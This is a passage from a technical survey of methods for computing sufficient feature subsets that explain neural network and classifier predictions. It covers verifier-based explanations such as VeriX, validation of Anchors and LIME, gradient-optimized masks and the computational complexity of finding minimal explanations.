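| Hepatitis | 19 | 11.4 | 0.06 s | 9.4 | 2.89 s |
| Heart disease ("cleve") | 13 | 8.6 | 0.32 s | 7.9 | 5.14 s |
| Back pain | 32 | 19.3 | 0.85 s | not finished | – |

Across all the datasets, the subset-minimal explanations contained 60% of the features on average, and some examples needed every feature. Minimum explanations were usually only slightly smaller, so Ignatiev and colleagues doubted that finding them was worth the extra time.

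For the votes in Congress, Ignatiev and colleagues explained predictions for the same Republican as Shih and colleagues. The explanation for Shih and colleagues' Bayesian network classifier needed nine votes, while those for four separately trained neural networks needed three to five. Ignatiev and colleagues suggest that neural networks may generalise better, but the comparison is between different classifiers, and a classifier that ignores most votes also has short explanations.

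The method scaled poorly to MNIST digits, even though the networks had only 15 or 20 hidden neurons and only had to distinguish two digits, such as 1 and 3. The MILP solver took 53 seconds on average to find a subset-minimal explanation, while none of the SMT solvers found one within an hour. No solver found a minimum explanation in that time. The subset-minimal explanations contained 64% of the 784 pixels on average.

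For images, the explanation also depended on the order in which the algorithm traversed the pixels. When it went from the top left corner to the bottom right, it freed the top of the image and kept the bottom. This explanation is logically correct, but a reader learns little about the digit from it. Starting with the pixels far from the centre, or with the dark pixels, gave different explanations for the same images.

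### From all inputs to a ball around one input

With the full domain, all free pixels can change at once, each to any value from black to white. Most of the resulting images are noise, but a pixel must stay in the explanation if freeing it allows even one noisy image that the network classifies differently. Some networks still have small explanations, such as Darwiche's three white pixels. For other networks, Wu and colleagues consider such unlimited changes unrealistic and too coarse to be useful.

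Their program, VeriX, therefore limits how far each free feature may move. A set S is sufficient at perturbation radius ε if F(z) = F(x) for every input z with

z_i = x_i for i in S, and |z_i − x_i| ≤ ε for every other i.

These inputs form a ball around x in which every feature is within ε of its observed value. The deletion algorithm and the proof that it works stay the same, because fixing more features still only removes inputs from consideration.

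The result now depends on ε. Suppose again that the lender's features can take fractional values. The applicant scores 7 and can lose up to 4 points. Each free feature can lower the score by up to ε times the size of its weight.

| ε | Largest loss with nothing fixed | Abductive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.6 | the empty set |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} |
| 0.6 | 5.4 | {1}, {2,3}, {2,4}, {3,4} |
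| 0.7 | 6.3 | all six pairs |
| 1 | 9 | {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4}, {2,3,4} |

A set that is sufficient at one radius is also sufficient at any smaller one, because the smaller ball lies inside the larger. It may not be sufficient at a larger radius. For example, {1} is sufficient at ε = 0.6 but not at 0.7. The guarantee is also local, so at ε = 0.6 it covers an applicant whose savings are somewhat below the observed value, but not one who has no savings.

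Wu and colleagues show the same dependence on a handwritten 0. As they lowered ε from 100% of the brightness range to 10% and then 5%, more pixels could vary. At 1% all of them could, so the explanation was empty. An empty explanation means that the network gives the same class to every image in the ball. The network is therefore robust within that ball, but the explanation does not identify which pixels matter. Wu and colleagues see no single right value for ε and suggest colouring the pixels by the radius at which they become free, then letting the user choose the radius.

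The radius is harder to interpret for text. In *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) explain the predictions of a transformer that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They let the embedding of each free word move by up to 0.05. In one sentence about a children's film, fixing "intelligent" and "movies" guaranteed the prediction. But there may be no other word's embedding within that distance, in which case the guarantee does not cover replacing even one word. La Malfa and colleagues had earlier avoided this problem by letting each free word change into one of its closest neighbours in the vocabulary.

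Because the verifier only checks inputs in a ball around x, the size of an explanation partly measures how robust the network is near x. Wu and colleagues compared two small MNIST networks at ε = 5%, one trained normally and one also trained on adversarial examples (images altered to cause mistakes). For correctly classified digits, adversarial training raised the share with an empty explanation from 4% to 52%, and reduced the average size of the remaining explanations from 177 pixels to 128. They take this as a sign that the network had learned which pixels carry the key information. It could also just mean that the network had become less sensitive to small changes in brightness.

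### How VeriX and VeriX+ choose the order

VeriX chooses its traversal order with a quick test that changes one pixel at a time, by setting it to 0 or inverting its brightness, and measures how much the predicted class's score drops. It then tries to free the pixels from the smallest drop to the largest. This test is much like the single-feature masking that Carter and colleagues compared with BackSelect. In VeriX, a poor ranking can make the explanation larger but never invalid, because the verifier checks every step.

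On MNIST at ε = 5%, Wu and colleagues got explanations averaging 181 pixels with this order and 294 with a random one. The difference was smaller on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs: 357 pixels compared with 384, at ε = 0.5%. The explanations often included black background pixels. The network's prediction for a handwritten 2 also depends on certain pixels not being white, because white pixels there could turn the digit into a 0 or a 3. The lender's x4 is in {1,4} for the same reason.

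VeriX's successor, VeriX+, takes ε into account when it ranks the features. Setting a pixel to 0 can be a much larger change than the ball allows, so VeriX+ instead lets one feature range from x_i − ε to x_i + ε, keeps the others fixed, and calculates a lower bound on the score of the predicted class. It uses bound propagation, which passes the range of possible values through the network layer by layer. This is fast and never leaves out a possible value, though it can make the range too wide. VeriX+ first tries to free the features with the highest lower bounds.

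For the lender's rule at ε = 1, freeing x1 alone gives a lower bound of 4, and freeing any other single feature gives 5. With ties broken by number, the order is 2, 3, 4, 1. The deletion algorithm frees x2 and x3 and returns {1,4}, which is a minimum explanation.

The new order made explanations much smaller for some networks but barely changed their size for others. For a convolutional network on traffic signs, the average size fell from 569 pixels to 356 at ε = 1%. For one on MNIST, it fell from 106 to 101 at ε = 5%. These averages exclude images with an empty explanation. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024), a longer version of the paper, speculates that the MNIST explanations were already close to the minimum.

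Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) object in *FAME* that choosing a good order is circular, because it requires knowing which features are important, and the explanation is supposed to reveal that. Their method frees features in batches without a traversal order. The guarantee holds for any order, but a pixel may be missing from a VeriX+ explanation only because it came early in the traversal order, as x1 did in the order 1,2,3,4.

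### Freeing many features at once

Both search procedures in VeriX+ test groups of features to reduce the number of calls to the verifier. The binary search splits the ordered list in half and checks whether the whole first half can vary. If it can, a single call frees all of those features. If not, the search splits that half again. It then does the same with the second half. It finds the same set that the one-by-one algorithm would find in that order.

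The number of calls depends on how many features are irrelevant. If all of them are, two calls are enough. If none are, the search takes more calls than the one-by-one algorithm, 3n/2 − 1 instead of n when n is a power of two. On the lender's rule in the order 1,2,3,4, it takes five calls instead of four and again returns {2,3,4}.

QuickXplain, which Ulrich Junker published in 2004 for finding conflicts between constraints, can also change the order in which it tests features. If the first half cannot vary, it tries the second half before splitting further. With the order 1,2,3,4, it first checks whether x1 and x2 can both vary. They can't, because the score could drop to 2. It then tries x3 and x4, and frees both because the score cannot fall below 3. Two more calls show that neither x1 nor x2 can be freed as well. The result, {1,2}, takes four calls and has one feature fewer than the set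 the binary search found.

QuickXplain reduced the explanations for the convolutional traffic-sign network from 569 pixels to 506 on average when it used VeriX's original ranking. With the ranking from bound propagation, it removed only half a pixel on average and took longer than the binary search. A good initial ranking seems to leave few unnecessary pixels for QuickXplain to remove.

Testing pixels in groups saved more verifier calls when the explanations were small. With QuickXplain and the bound-propagation order, the convolutional MNIST network needed 211 calls on average for 784 pixels, and its explanations contained 82 pixels. A convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, needed 985 calls for 1,024 pixels. Its explanations contained 489 pixels, which left few large groups that could vary together.

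VeriX+ also makes the individual verifier calls faster. With ten classes, a proof has to show that none of the nine other classes can overtake the predicted one. VeriX+ checks the class with the next-highest score first, because it is the most likely to overtake. It can stop as soon as it finds a class that can overtake, but it still needs all nine checks if the feature can vary without changing the prediction.

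### When the verifier gives up

The proof of subset-minimality assumes that the verifier always reaches an answer, but in practice it may run out of time. Wu and colleagues allowed 300 seconds per call. If a call times out, VeriX keeps the feature. The explanation is still sufficient, because VeriX frees a feature only after the verifier proves that doing so cannot change the prediction, but it may contain features that could have been freed.

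Wu and colleagues measured this effect by replacing Marabou with DeepPoly, a faster verifier that only propagates bounds and is inconclusive when they are too loose. The average explanation grew from 181 pixels to 331 on MNIST, but only from 357 to 385 on traffic signs, probably because the smaller ε there kept the bounds tight. A large explanation from an approximate verifier may mean that the network depends on many pixels or only that the bounds are loose. For larger networks, *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) proposes "verifier-optimal" explanations as a more realistic goal.

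### Checking heuristic explanations with formal tools

A verifier can also check explanations from other methods, and one call is enough to decide whether a given set is sufficient. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) did this for boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees.

Ignatiev and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies animals. The program Anchors explained the model's classification of a pit viper as a reptile by its lack of hair, milk, teeth and fins. A toad in the same dataset also lacks all four, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. To repair the explanation, the researchers ran the deletion algorithm, trying to remove the features outside the explanation first so that those inside had the best chance of staying. The repaired explanation had six conditions: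 no feathers, no milk, no fins, no legs, a backbone and a tail.

They then checked explanations for every distinct example in five datasets, from both Anchors and LIME. The models had 50 trees per class.

| Dataset | Anchors: not sufficient | Anchors: sufficient and minimal | LIME: not sufficient | LIME: sufficient and minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (adult) | 80.5% | 17.9% | 61.3% | 30.8% |
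| Loans (lending) | 3.0% | 97.0% | 24.0% | 75.6% |
| Reoffending (recidivism) | 99.4% | 0.2% | 94.1% | 1.3% |
| Reoffending (compas) | 84.4% | 13.9% | 71.9% | 7.5% |
| Credit (german) | 99.7% | 0.1% | 85.3% | 0.1% |

The remaining explanations were sufficient but included unnecessary features. Anchors did well on the loan data, where one or two features are usually enough to determine the prediction. Its explanations averaged 1.3 features there, and the checked ones averaged 1.4. On the German credit data, its explanations averaged 2.2 features, while the subset-minimal sets averaged 9.0. The Anchors explanations were shorter because they left out features needed to guarantee the prediction.

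Marques-Silva concludes from these figures that nobody should use such explanations where trust matters. That is too strong if Anchors is judged by probabilistic sufficiency, because the formal check rejects an explanation that holds for 95% of inputs just as it rejects one that holds for half. Telling the two apart requires counting the counterexamples. Marques-Silva cites work that did so and found a substantial chance of a different prediction, and *Automated Explanation Selection for Scientific Discovery* (2024) mentions a formal analysis that found Anchors' accuracy estimates for its explanations unrealistically high. So Anchors may also fall short of its own standard, though one cannot tell from the percentages in the table. LIME is easier to defend, because it ranks features and its ranking does not imply that the top few are sufficient.

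Another objection, which Marques-Silva acknowledges, is that the check treats every combination of feature values as possible, so a counterexample might be a ten-year-old with a doctorate. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) describes a fairer test, which extracts rules about the features from the data and ignores counterexamples that break them. With these rules, most results for Anchors were above 60% correct, and most for SHAP, another attribution method, were above 80%. Impossible inputs accounted for part of the earlier failures, but many explanations still failed, and most of the correct ones were not minimal.

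Wu and colleagues tested Anchors on images by keeping the part of each image it had selected and replacing the rest with parts of other images from the same dataset. After 10 replacements per image, 85 of 100 MNIST explanations had preserved the prediction every time. After 1,000 replacements, only 37 had. For traffic signs, the number fell from 72 to 15. The same table reports 100% for VeriX, but only for brightness changes of at most 5% or 0.5%. This is a much easier condition than a new background, so the result does not show that VeriX explanations would preserve the prediction under these replacements.

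In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) used a verifier to check whether explanations from Anchors and SIS were robustly sufficient. They tested 100 images from each of three datasets and used the same kind of ball for every method.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 25% | 3% | 17% |
| SIS | 22% | 0% | 6% |

Verifiers that use approximations can miss a proof, so the true shares may be somewhat higher. Bassan and colleagues attribute the failures to sampling, which is correct for Anchors but not for SIS, whose backward selection does not sample. The SIS guarantee covers only one masked image, which may lie far outside the ball. An SIS can therefore fail this check even if the search made no error, because the network can give the same prediction for the few remaining pixels on a blank background but a different one when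 the rest of the original photograph varies slightly.

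## Masks optimized by gradient descent

Many image classifiers take photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 pixels. Backward selection would need about 1.3 billion model runs to order these pixels, and the one-by-one deletion algorithm would need 50,176 proofs. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, obtained a mask for a photograph of this size in 300 steps of gradient descent. As in Batched Gradient SIS, each step takes one forward pass to compute the score and one backward pass to compute its derivatives, regardless of the number of features.

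Gradient descent has other advantages besides speed. A weight that has fallen can rise again, whereas backward selection never restores a feature it has removed and the deletion algorithm never reconsiders one it has freed. All the weights also change together, so the mask can respond to the combined effect of several regions. The method needs only gradients, so it runs on networks far too large for any verifier. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (Xing, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) applies it to models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that answer questions about images in free text.

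### The preservation objective

The mask m has a weight between 0 and 1 for each feature. With b as the vector of baseline values, the network receives

x_m = m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ b.

A weight of 1 keeps the feature, a weight of 0 replaces it with its baseline value, and a weight of 0.3 blends the two. If every weight is 0 or 1, x_m is the same masked input that a test of baseline sufficiency would use. The preservation objective is to choose m so as to maximize

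f_c(x_m) − λ1 Σ m_i − λ2 Σ |∇m_i|^β,

where f_c is the score of the predicted class. The second term penalizes the size of the mask. The third penalizes its roughness, since ∇m_i measures how much the weight of pixel i differs from its neighbours' weights. With β = 3, one sharp jump costs more than several small steps. Fong and Vedaldi introduced the roughness term for the mirror-image problem, finding the smallest region whose deletion destroys the prediction. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, write out the preservation version with both penalties.

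The roughness term prevents unnatural patterns that exploit quirks of the network. In one early test, a mask meant to delete a cup produced swirls along the cup's rim instead. For the same reason, Fong and Vedaldi optimize a coarse mask of 28 by 28 weights, enlarge it to the size of the photograph, and shift it at random by a few pixels at each step. Their baseline is usually a heavily blurred copy of the photograph.

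These measures also make the result easier to read than scattered pixels. Fong and colleagues' mask for a banjo, limited to 5% of the image, covered the fretboard. But a preference for smooth regions can conflict with finding the smallest subset. If a network needs only two distant pixels, a mask with a strong roughness penalty will not select only those two.

### One step at a time

For a table of data, whose columns have no neighbours, the roughness term disappears. The simplest update is then

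m_i ← m_i + η (∂f_c/∂m_i − λ1),

where η is the step size. Any weight that leaves the range from 0 to 1 goes back to the nearest end. A feature gains weight if it raises the score by more than the penalty, and loses weight otherwise. Fong and Vedaldi use Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight and carries some momentum over from earlier steps.

For the lender's applicant (1,1,1,0) and the all-zeros baseline, the masked score is 3m1 + 2m2 + 2m3, so its derivatives with respect to the four mask weights are 3, 2, 2 and 0. If all the mask weights start at 0.5, with a step size of 0.1 and λ1 = 2.5, they change as follows.

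| Step | m1 | m2 | m3 | m4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The result is {1}, the minimum sufficient subset at the original threshold of 3 points. With λ1 = 1.5, the weights of x2 and x3 would have risen instead, and the result would have been {1,2,3}. The size of the result therefore depends on the penalty λ1, which the user has to guess.

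### Fixing the size in advance

Fong and colleagues criticize the original objective because it combines score, size and roughness, which have no common unit. Different values of λ1 and λ2 give different masks, and there is no way to tell which trade-off is right. Their version fixes the share of the image that the mask may keep and maximizes only the score, using masks that are smooth by construction. To enforce the share, it sorts the mask's weights and penalizes their distance from a list of zeros followed by ones, where the proportion of ones equals the share. This penalty also pushes the weights towards 0 and 1. The program repeats the optimization for 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the image, with 1,600 steps each, and returns the smallest mask whose score reaches a chosen level.

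"Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks" calls the smallest mask found that reaches a chosen score "extremal" and states that no smaller mask can reach that score. This would follow if the optimizer found the best mask at every size, but gradient descent doesn't guarantee that. The sizes tested are also far apart, so if the 20% mask succeeds and the 10% mask fails, a mask covering 12% of the input might still have been enough.

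### Half a guarantor

Suppose the lender raises the threshold to 4 points. The mask with the smallest total weight that still reaches it has x1 fully on, contributing 3 points, because x1 adds the most points per unit of weight. The remaining point requires another half unit of weight, placed on x2, on x3, or split between them, so the total weight is 1.5.

The mask's weights add up to one and a half, so the mask doesn't correspond to any subset of the features. A weight of one half on x3, for example, represents half a guarantor, which no applicant can have, although the rule can still score it. The smallest sufficient subsets are {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3}, and rounding the mask may not produce one of them. Keeping only the features with weights above one half leaves {1}, which scores 3 and fails. Keeping every feature with a weight above zero gives {1,2} if the whole half went to x2, but {1,2,3},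 which has one feature too many, if x2 and x3 share it.

The penalized objective doesn't work well here either, because no λ1 singles out a two-feature set. Values between 0 and 2 give {1,2,3}, and values between 2 and 3 give {1}. At exactly 2, {1,2} and {1,3} are optimal, but so is every other way of dividing weight between x2 and x3. With the size set to two, the fixed-size version does better because its optimum is an actual subset of the features. The masks (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0) both score 5, but the sorting penalty is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

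For a linear score, the fractional answer still gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest sufficient subset. No mask with a total weight below 1.5 reaches 4 points, so no single feature is enough, and a sufficient subset of two features is as small as possible. The same reasoning would work for a neural network if we could find the true optimum of the relaxed problem. But gradient descent finds only a mask that small changes don't improve, so we can't use that mask's total weight as a lower bound.

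### Where the descent gets stuck

A network's score is generally not a concave function of the mask, so the result can depend on the starting point. Suppose the earlier model that requires both a signature and a stamp has a masked score of m1 × m2, with a penalty of 0.4 per unit of weight. The penalized score is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 if both features are kept and 0 if neither is. If both weights start at 0.5, the derivative for each is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, and they rise to 1. If they start at 0.3, the derivatives are −0.1, and both weights fall to 0.

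Fong and colleagues avoid this trap by starting with everything preserved, but their sorting penalty can create others. With the lender's rule and room for two features, a mask that has settled on {2,3} stays close to it even though {1,2} scores one point more, because once a tiny amount of weight has moved from x3 to x1, moving more raises the penalty faster than the score.

Two later methods try to make getting stuck in a local optimum less likely, though neither guarantees the best mask. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) report in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* that an optimizer with momentum was key to avoiding local optima. Xing and colleagues add a penalty that makes the problem smoother at the start and then fades.

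Both methods also combine preservation with deletion. The mask should keep the evidence for a class, and the rest of the input should no longer indicate that class. This objective can favour a mask larger than the smallest sufficient subset. For example, if a film review praises the acting in two places and either passage is enough for a positive prediction, the smallest sufficient subset includes only one of them, but the combined objective favours keeping both.

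Brinner and Zarrieß want whole phrases because a word such as "good" means something else after "not". They therefore give each word i a height w_i and a width σ_i, and compute the weight of word j as

m_j = sigmoid( Σ_i w_i exp(−d(i,j)² / σ_i) ),

where d(i,j) is the distance between the two words and the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A word with a large width pulls its neighbours into the explanation. The objective rewards large widths but doesn't impose them, so the mask can still have a sharp edge where the prediction calls for one.

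### Getting back to a real subset

The simplest way to fix the rounding problem is to use the mask only to rank the features, then restore them in that order with FindSIS. Suppose the lender's mask at a threshold of 4 is (1, 0.3, 0.2, 0). Restoring x1 gives 3 points and restoring x2 gives 5, so the result is {1,2}. The restoration takes at most one forward pass per feature.

The check restores the guarantee of baseline sufficiency, however the optimization went, but the subset may still be larger than necessary. The last feature restored was needed to reach the threshold, but an earlier one may be superfluous. Proposition 1 rules this out for single features when the order comes from BackSelect. When the order comes from a mask, one would have to check by trying to remove each feature from the result.

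Alternatively, the optimizer can work with real subsets from the start. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, do this for text, on the grounds that a continuous mask does not reflect the conditions under which people test explanations. Their gradient search keeps a number s_i for each word and, at each step, draws a mask that keeps word i with probability sigmoid(s_i). A random draw has no useful derivative, so they use the Gumbel-Softmax estimator, which replaces the draw with

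z_i = sigmoid( (s_i + r_i) / T ).

Here r_i is random noise, the difference between two draws from the Gumbel distribution, and T is a small positive number called the temperature. The value z_i exceeds one half with probability sigmoid(s_i). For a discrete mask, the model receives z_i rounded to 0 or 1, and the backward pass uses the gradient of the unrounded z_i.

Under the lender's rule, suppose x1 is always kept, and x2 and x3 are each kept with probability 0.25. The average score is 4, the same as with the fractional mask, but 56% of the draws keep only x1 and score 3, which is too low for approval. Sampling therefore exposes a failure that the fractional mask misses, provided the loss depends on whether the lender approves. If the loss used only the average score, sampling would make no difference.

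Hase and colleagues penalize the squared difference between the expected number of kept words and a target of 5% of the text. After every 20 updates, they measure how well the actual top-ranked words preserve the prediction, and they return the best state found. These checks count towards a budget of 1,000 forward and backward passes per explanation. They prefer a discrete local search, which found better subsets within the same budget.

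### Rate-distortion explanations

All the masks so far relax baseline sufficiency. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, relax probabilistic sufficiency instead. They borrow their terms from data compression, where a shorter description of a signal (a lower rate) usually means a larger error when someone reconstructs it (the distortion). Here the description is the set S of features kept, and its distortion is

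D(S) = E [ ½ (f(x) − f(y))² ],

where y takes the features in S from x and draws the others from a distribution. The task is to find the smallest set whose distortion stays below a limit.

For a classifier that outputs only 0 or 1, limiting the distortion D(S) is equivalent to requiring probabilistic sufficiency. The squared difference is 1 when the prediction changes and 0 when it does not, so D(S) is half the probability of a change. A set is therefore sufficient at level δ exactly when D(S) ≤ (1 − δ)/2. At the original threshold of 3 points, if only x1 is fixed, the lender's decision stays yes for seven in eight fillings, so the distortion of {1} is 1/16.

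The relaxation gives each feature a weight s_i between 0 and 1 and blends its observed value with a random one:

y = s ⊙ x + (1 − s) ⊙ n, with n drawn from the distribution.

Gradient descent then minimizes D(s) + λ Σ s_i. This creates another form of the rounding problem, because the distortion of a fractional mask is not the distortion of any set.

Each step also needs an average over all possible values of n. Macdonald and colleagues avoid sampling by treating the values in each layer as if they were normally distributed and passing only their means and variances through the network. The result is an approximation, so a low computed distortion does not guarantee that the true distortion is low.

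To compare their masks with attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP, they started from random images, fixed pixels at their original values in order of relevance, and measured how quickly the distortion fell. On MNIST, their ranking reduced distortion fastest. For a handwritten 6, the most relevant area was at the top, where a 6 differs from a 0 or an 8. On STL-10, a collection of larger photographs, their ranking was best when few pixels were fixed, but not over the whole range. They expected this because the penalty produces masks that select only a few pixels. The test used 50 images per dataset and evaluated the ranking, so it didn't require choosing a cutoff.

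*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) extends the approach to any differentiable model and to masks over other representations of the input. Its examples come from audio and simulated cities. *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes CartoonX, a method that uses such a mask and can show larger structures in an image that led to a mistake. The paper also formulates the problem using a fixed number of features, much like the 2019 fixed-size masks.

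Researchers have also optimized masks over the internal parts of a network. Fong and colleagues masked the channels of an intermediate layer, and *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) later compared several ways of learning masks over the components of language models. These masks show which parts of the model, rather than of the input, are enough for an output.

### Nearly binary masks

The most recent of the image methods, SEAMS, reduces the rounding problem by design. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, compute the weights from non-negative numbers u_i as

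m_i = min(1, α u_i / mean(u)).

The pixels share a limited budget α, which the optimizer also adjusts and the objective penalizes. If one u_i grows, the mean grows too, and every other pixel loses weight. Most weights end up close to 0 or 1. SEAMS minimizes the squared difference between the network's outputs for the original and masked images, rather than maximizing the score. For one photograph of a sundae, a network gave ice cream a probability of 0.47 and chocolate sauce 0.44. The SEAMS mask for ice cream was concentrated on the white scoop, with a budget of 1.6% of the image, and the mask for chocolate sauce was concentrated on the brown sauce, with a budget of 1.4%.

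Trędowicz and colleagues compared SEAMS with older masks on a vision transformer with 86 million parameters. They kept the 10% of pixels with the highest weights and filled in the rest by interpolating from those pixels and adding some noise. In the table, a forward and a backward pass count together as one pass, and iGOS++ is an earlier method that combines preservation and deletion.

| Method | Passes per image | Seconds per image | Class probability with 10% of pixels |
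|---|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 6,000 | 49.4 | 74.2% |
| Fixed-size masks of 2019 | 6,000 | 40.4 | 23.7% |
| iGOS++ | about 5,500 | 21.7 | 42.8% |

More optimization did not improve this result. On 100 of the images, SEAMS preserved a probability of 79.6% after 600 passes and 73.1% after 6,000. Trędowicz and colleagues explain that a longer run makes the mask sparser, so it ranks fewer of the pixels that the test keeps. Pixels spread evenly over the image also score well on this test, because interpolation can reconstruct much of the picture from them. On a smaller transformer, a random 10% of the pixels preserved 51.6%, not far below the 58.8% for SEAMS.

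Runs with different random seeds gave similar but not identical masks. For the class probability on that smaller transformer, the area covered by both masks in a pair averaged 62% of the area covered by at least one. Local optima may explain part of the difference, but each run also uses different random fillings.

The filling used for removed pixels matters more than the seed. During optimization, SEAMS fills them with a mixture of a blurred copy and a heavily distorted copy of the photograph. Ten masks preserved an average class probability of 93% with a blurred filling but only 68% with plain grey. For a photograph of a spaniel, switching to grey lowered the probability from 93% to 34%. Trędowicz and colleagues therefore describe their masks as sufficient only together with the filling. A ranking from such a mask can still lead to a subset that is sufficient on grey, but the forward passes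 that test the subset must also use grey.

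## How hard the smallest sufficient subset is to find

For neural networks, no known fast method always finds the smallest sufficient subset, whether by masking, proof or gradient descent. Results from computational complexity theory suggest that nobody will find one. The theory classifies problems by how quickly the work of solving them grows with their size. A problem counts as manageable if it can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³.

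The theorems are about deciding whether, for a given model, input and number k, there is a sufficient subset of at most k features. Finding the smallest sufficient subset is at least as hard, because comparing its size with k gives the answer.

### Linear models, trees and networks

Barceló and colleagues answered the question for robust sufficiency, with features that are 0 or 1 and free to take either value.

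For a perceptron, a linear model with a threshold like the lender's rule, the smallest sufficient subset can be found in polynomial time. The method is to calculate how much changing each feature would lower the score, then fix the k features with the largest drops. For the applicant (1,1,1,0), the drops are 3, 2, 2 and 2, so fixing x1 and any other feature gives the two-feature minimum already found by hand. This works because a feature's effect on the score does not depend on the other features.

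For decision trees, the question is NP-complete. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check the evidence for a yes answer in polynomial time, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest of these. Here the evidence is the set itself. A computer can check it quickly by going through the leaves that predict a different class and confirming that no input with the fixed values can reach them. But nobody knows how to find the set in polynomial time, and a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such method exists, but this is unproven (it is the P versus NP question), and nearly all the hardness results below depend on this assumption or similar ones.

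For multilayer networks, even checking whether a single set is sufficient is hard. The problem is coNP-complete. In coNP problems, a computer can quickly verify a "no" answer if given the right evidence, which here is a counterexample. Checking is hard because a network can represent any logical formula. For inputs of 0 or 1, ReLU(1 − x) computes "not x", and ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 2) computes "x1 and x2 and x3". Checking whether the empty set is sufficient for such a network means checking whether the formula has the same value for every assignment of its variables.

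Finding the smallest set for a network is Σ2p-complete. Σ2p contains the problems for which one could quickly check the evidence for a yes with a machine that answered any NP question in a single step. The sufficiency question has this form because it stacks two searches:

there is a set S of at most k features such that, for every z, F(x_S; z) = F(x).

Finding the smallest sufficient subset requires guessing a subset S of the input and then checking that no way of filling in the rest changes the prediction. A perfect verifier would do only the second part. Complexity theorists generally believe that Σ2p-complete problems, which have this two-part form, are harder than NP-complete ones.

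| Model | Checking one set | Finding the smallest set |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Decision tree | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Multilayer ReLU network | coNP-complete | Σ2p-complete |

### Baseline and probabilistic sufficiency

In 2025, Bassan and colleagues extended the Σ2p result to networks with continuous features and covered the other two kinds of sufficiency. When the features outside the set are replaced with baseline values, checking a set takes one run of the model, so the problem is only NP-complete.

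The proof encodes a logical formula φ, which is false when all its variables are true, in a network that outputs yes if φ is true or every feature is 1. The input is all ones and the baseline is all zeros, so keeping a set S of features means setting those features to 1 and the rest to 0. A set smaller than the whole input is sufficient exactly when this assignment makes φ true. An algorithm that decides whether a smaller sufficient set exists would therefore also decide whether φ has a solution, which is the classic NP-complete problem.

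Even a subset-minimal set is hard to find under baseline sufficiency. In the same network, the whole input is subset-minimal exactly when φ has no solution. Bassan and colleagues reach this conclusion about hardness in their 2026 paper on unifying formal explanations. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee subset-minimality for every network, which is why the guarantee for backward selection covers only the removal of single features. Robust sufficiency avoids this difficulty because a robustly sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added.

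Finding the smallest probabilistically sufficient subset is NP^PP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in the class NP^PP. PP contains problems of deciding whether more than half of all possible cases have some property. NP^PP contains problems for which one could quickly check a guess if one could solve any PP problem in a single step. Barceló and colleagues show that even for perceptrons, it is intractable to count exactly how many ways of filling in the remaining features keep a positive prediction, although the count can be approximated efficiently. For decision trees, finding a subset-minimal probabilistic set is NP-hard, whereas finding a subset-minimal robust set takes polynomial time.

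### Coming close to the minimum

The 2025 theorems rule out a guarantee that the returned set is at most twice as large as necessary, which would be good enough for most purposes, as well as much weaker guarantees. They hold for every ε > 0, where ε is a small constant, not the perturbation radius.

| Sufficiency | Finding the smallest set in a ReLU network | Coming within this factor of it is also hard |
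|---|---|---|
| Baseline | NP-complete | n^(1−ε), NP-hard |
| Probabilistic | NP^PP-hard | n^(1−ε), NP-hard |
| Robust | Σ2p-complete | n^(1/2−ε), Σ2p-hard |

For n = 784 pixels and ε = 0.1, n^(1−ε) is about 400 and n^(1/2−ε) is about 14. These numbers only illustrate the scale, because the theorems describe growth as n increases. If the smallest sufficient subset has at least one feature, the whole input is at most n times as large, so guaranteeing a factor of n^(1−ε) is barely better than returning the whole input without searching.

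Adding features to the puzzle network shows why the factor is so large. Suppose φ has 10 variables and the network has 990 extra features, which matter only to the test of whether every feature is 1. At most 10 features are enough if φ has a solution, but all 1,000 are necessary if it doesn't. A method guaranteed to come within a factor of 99 would return at most 990 features when φ has a solution, so we could tell from its answer whether one exists. As more features are added, the factor approaches n.

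(The published proof for baseline sufficiency takes a different route, through the largest clique in a graph, and has a gap. The sufficient sets it constructs are vertex covers, sets of points that touch every edge of a graph, and a simple algorithm approximates the smallest vertex cover within a factor of 2. The padded network gives the stated result without this step.)

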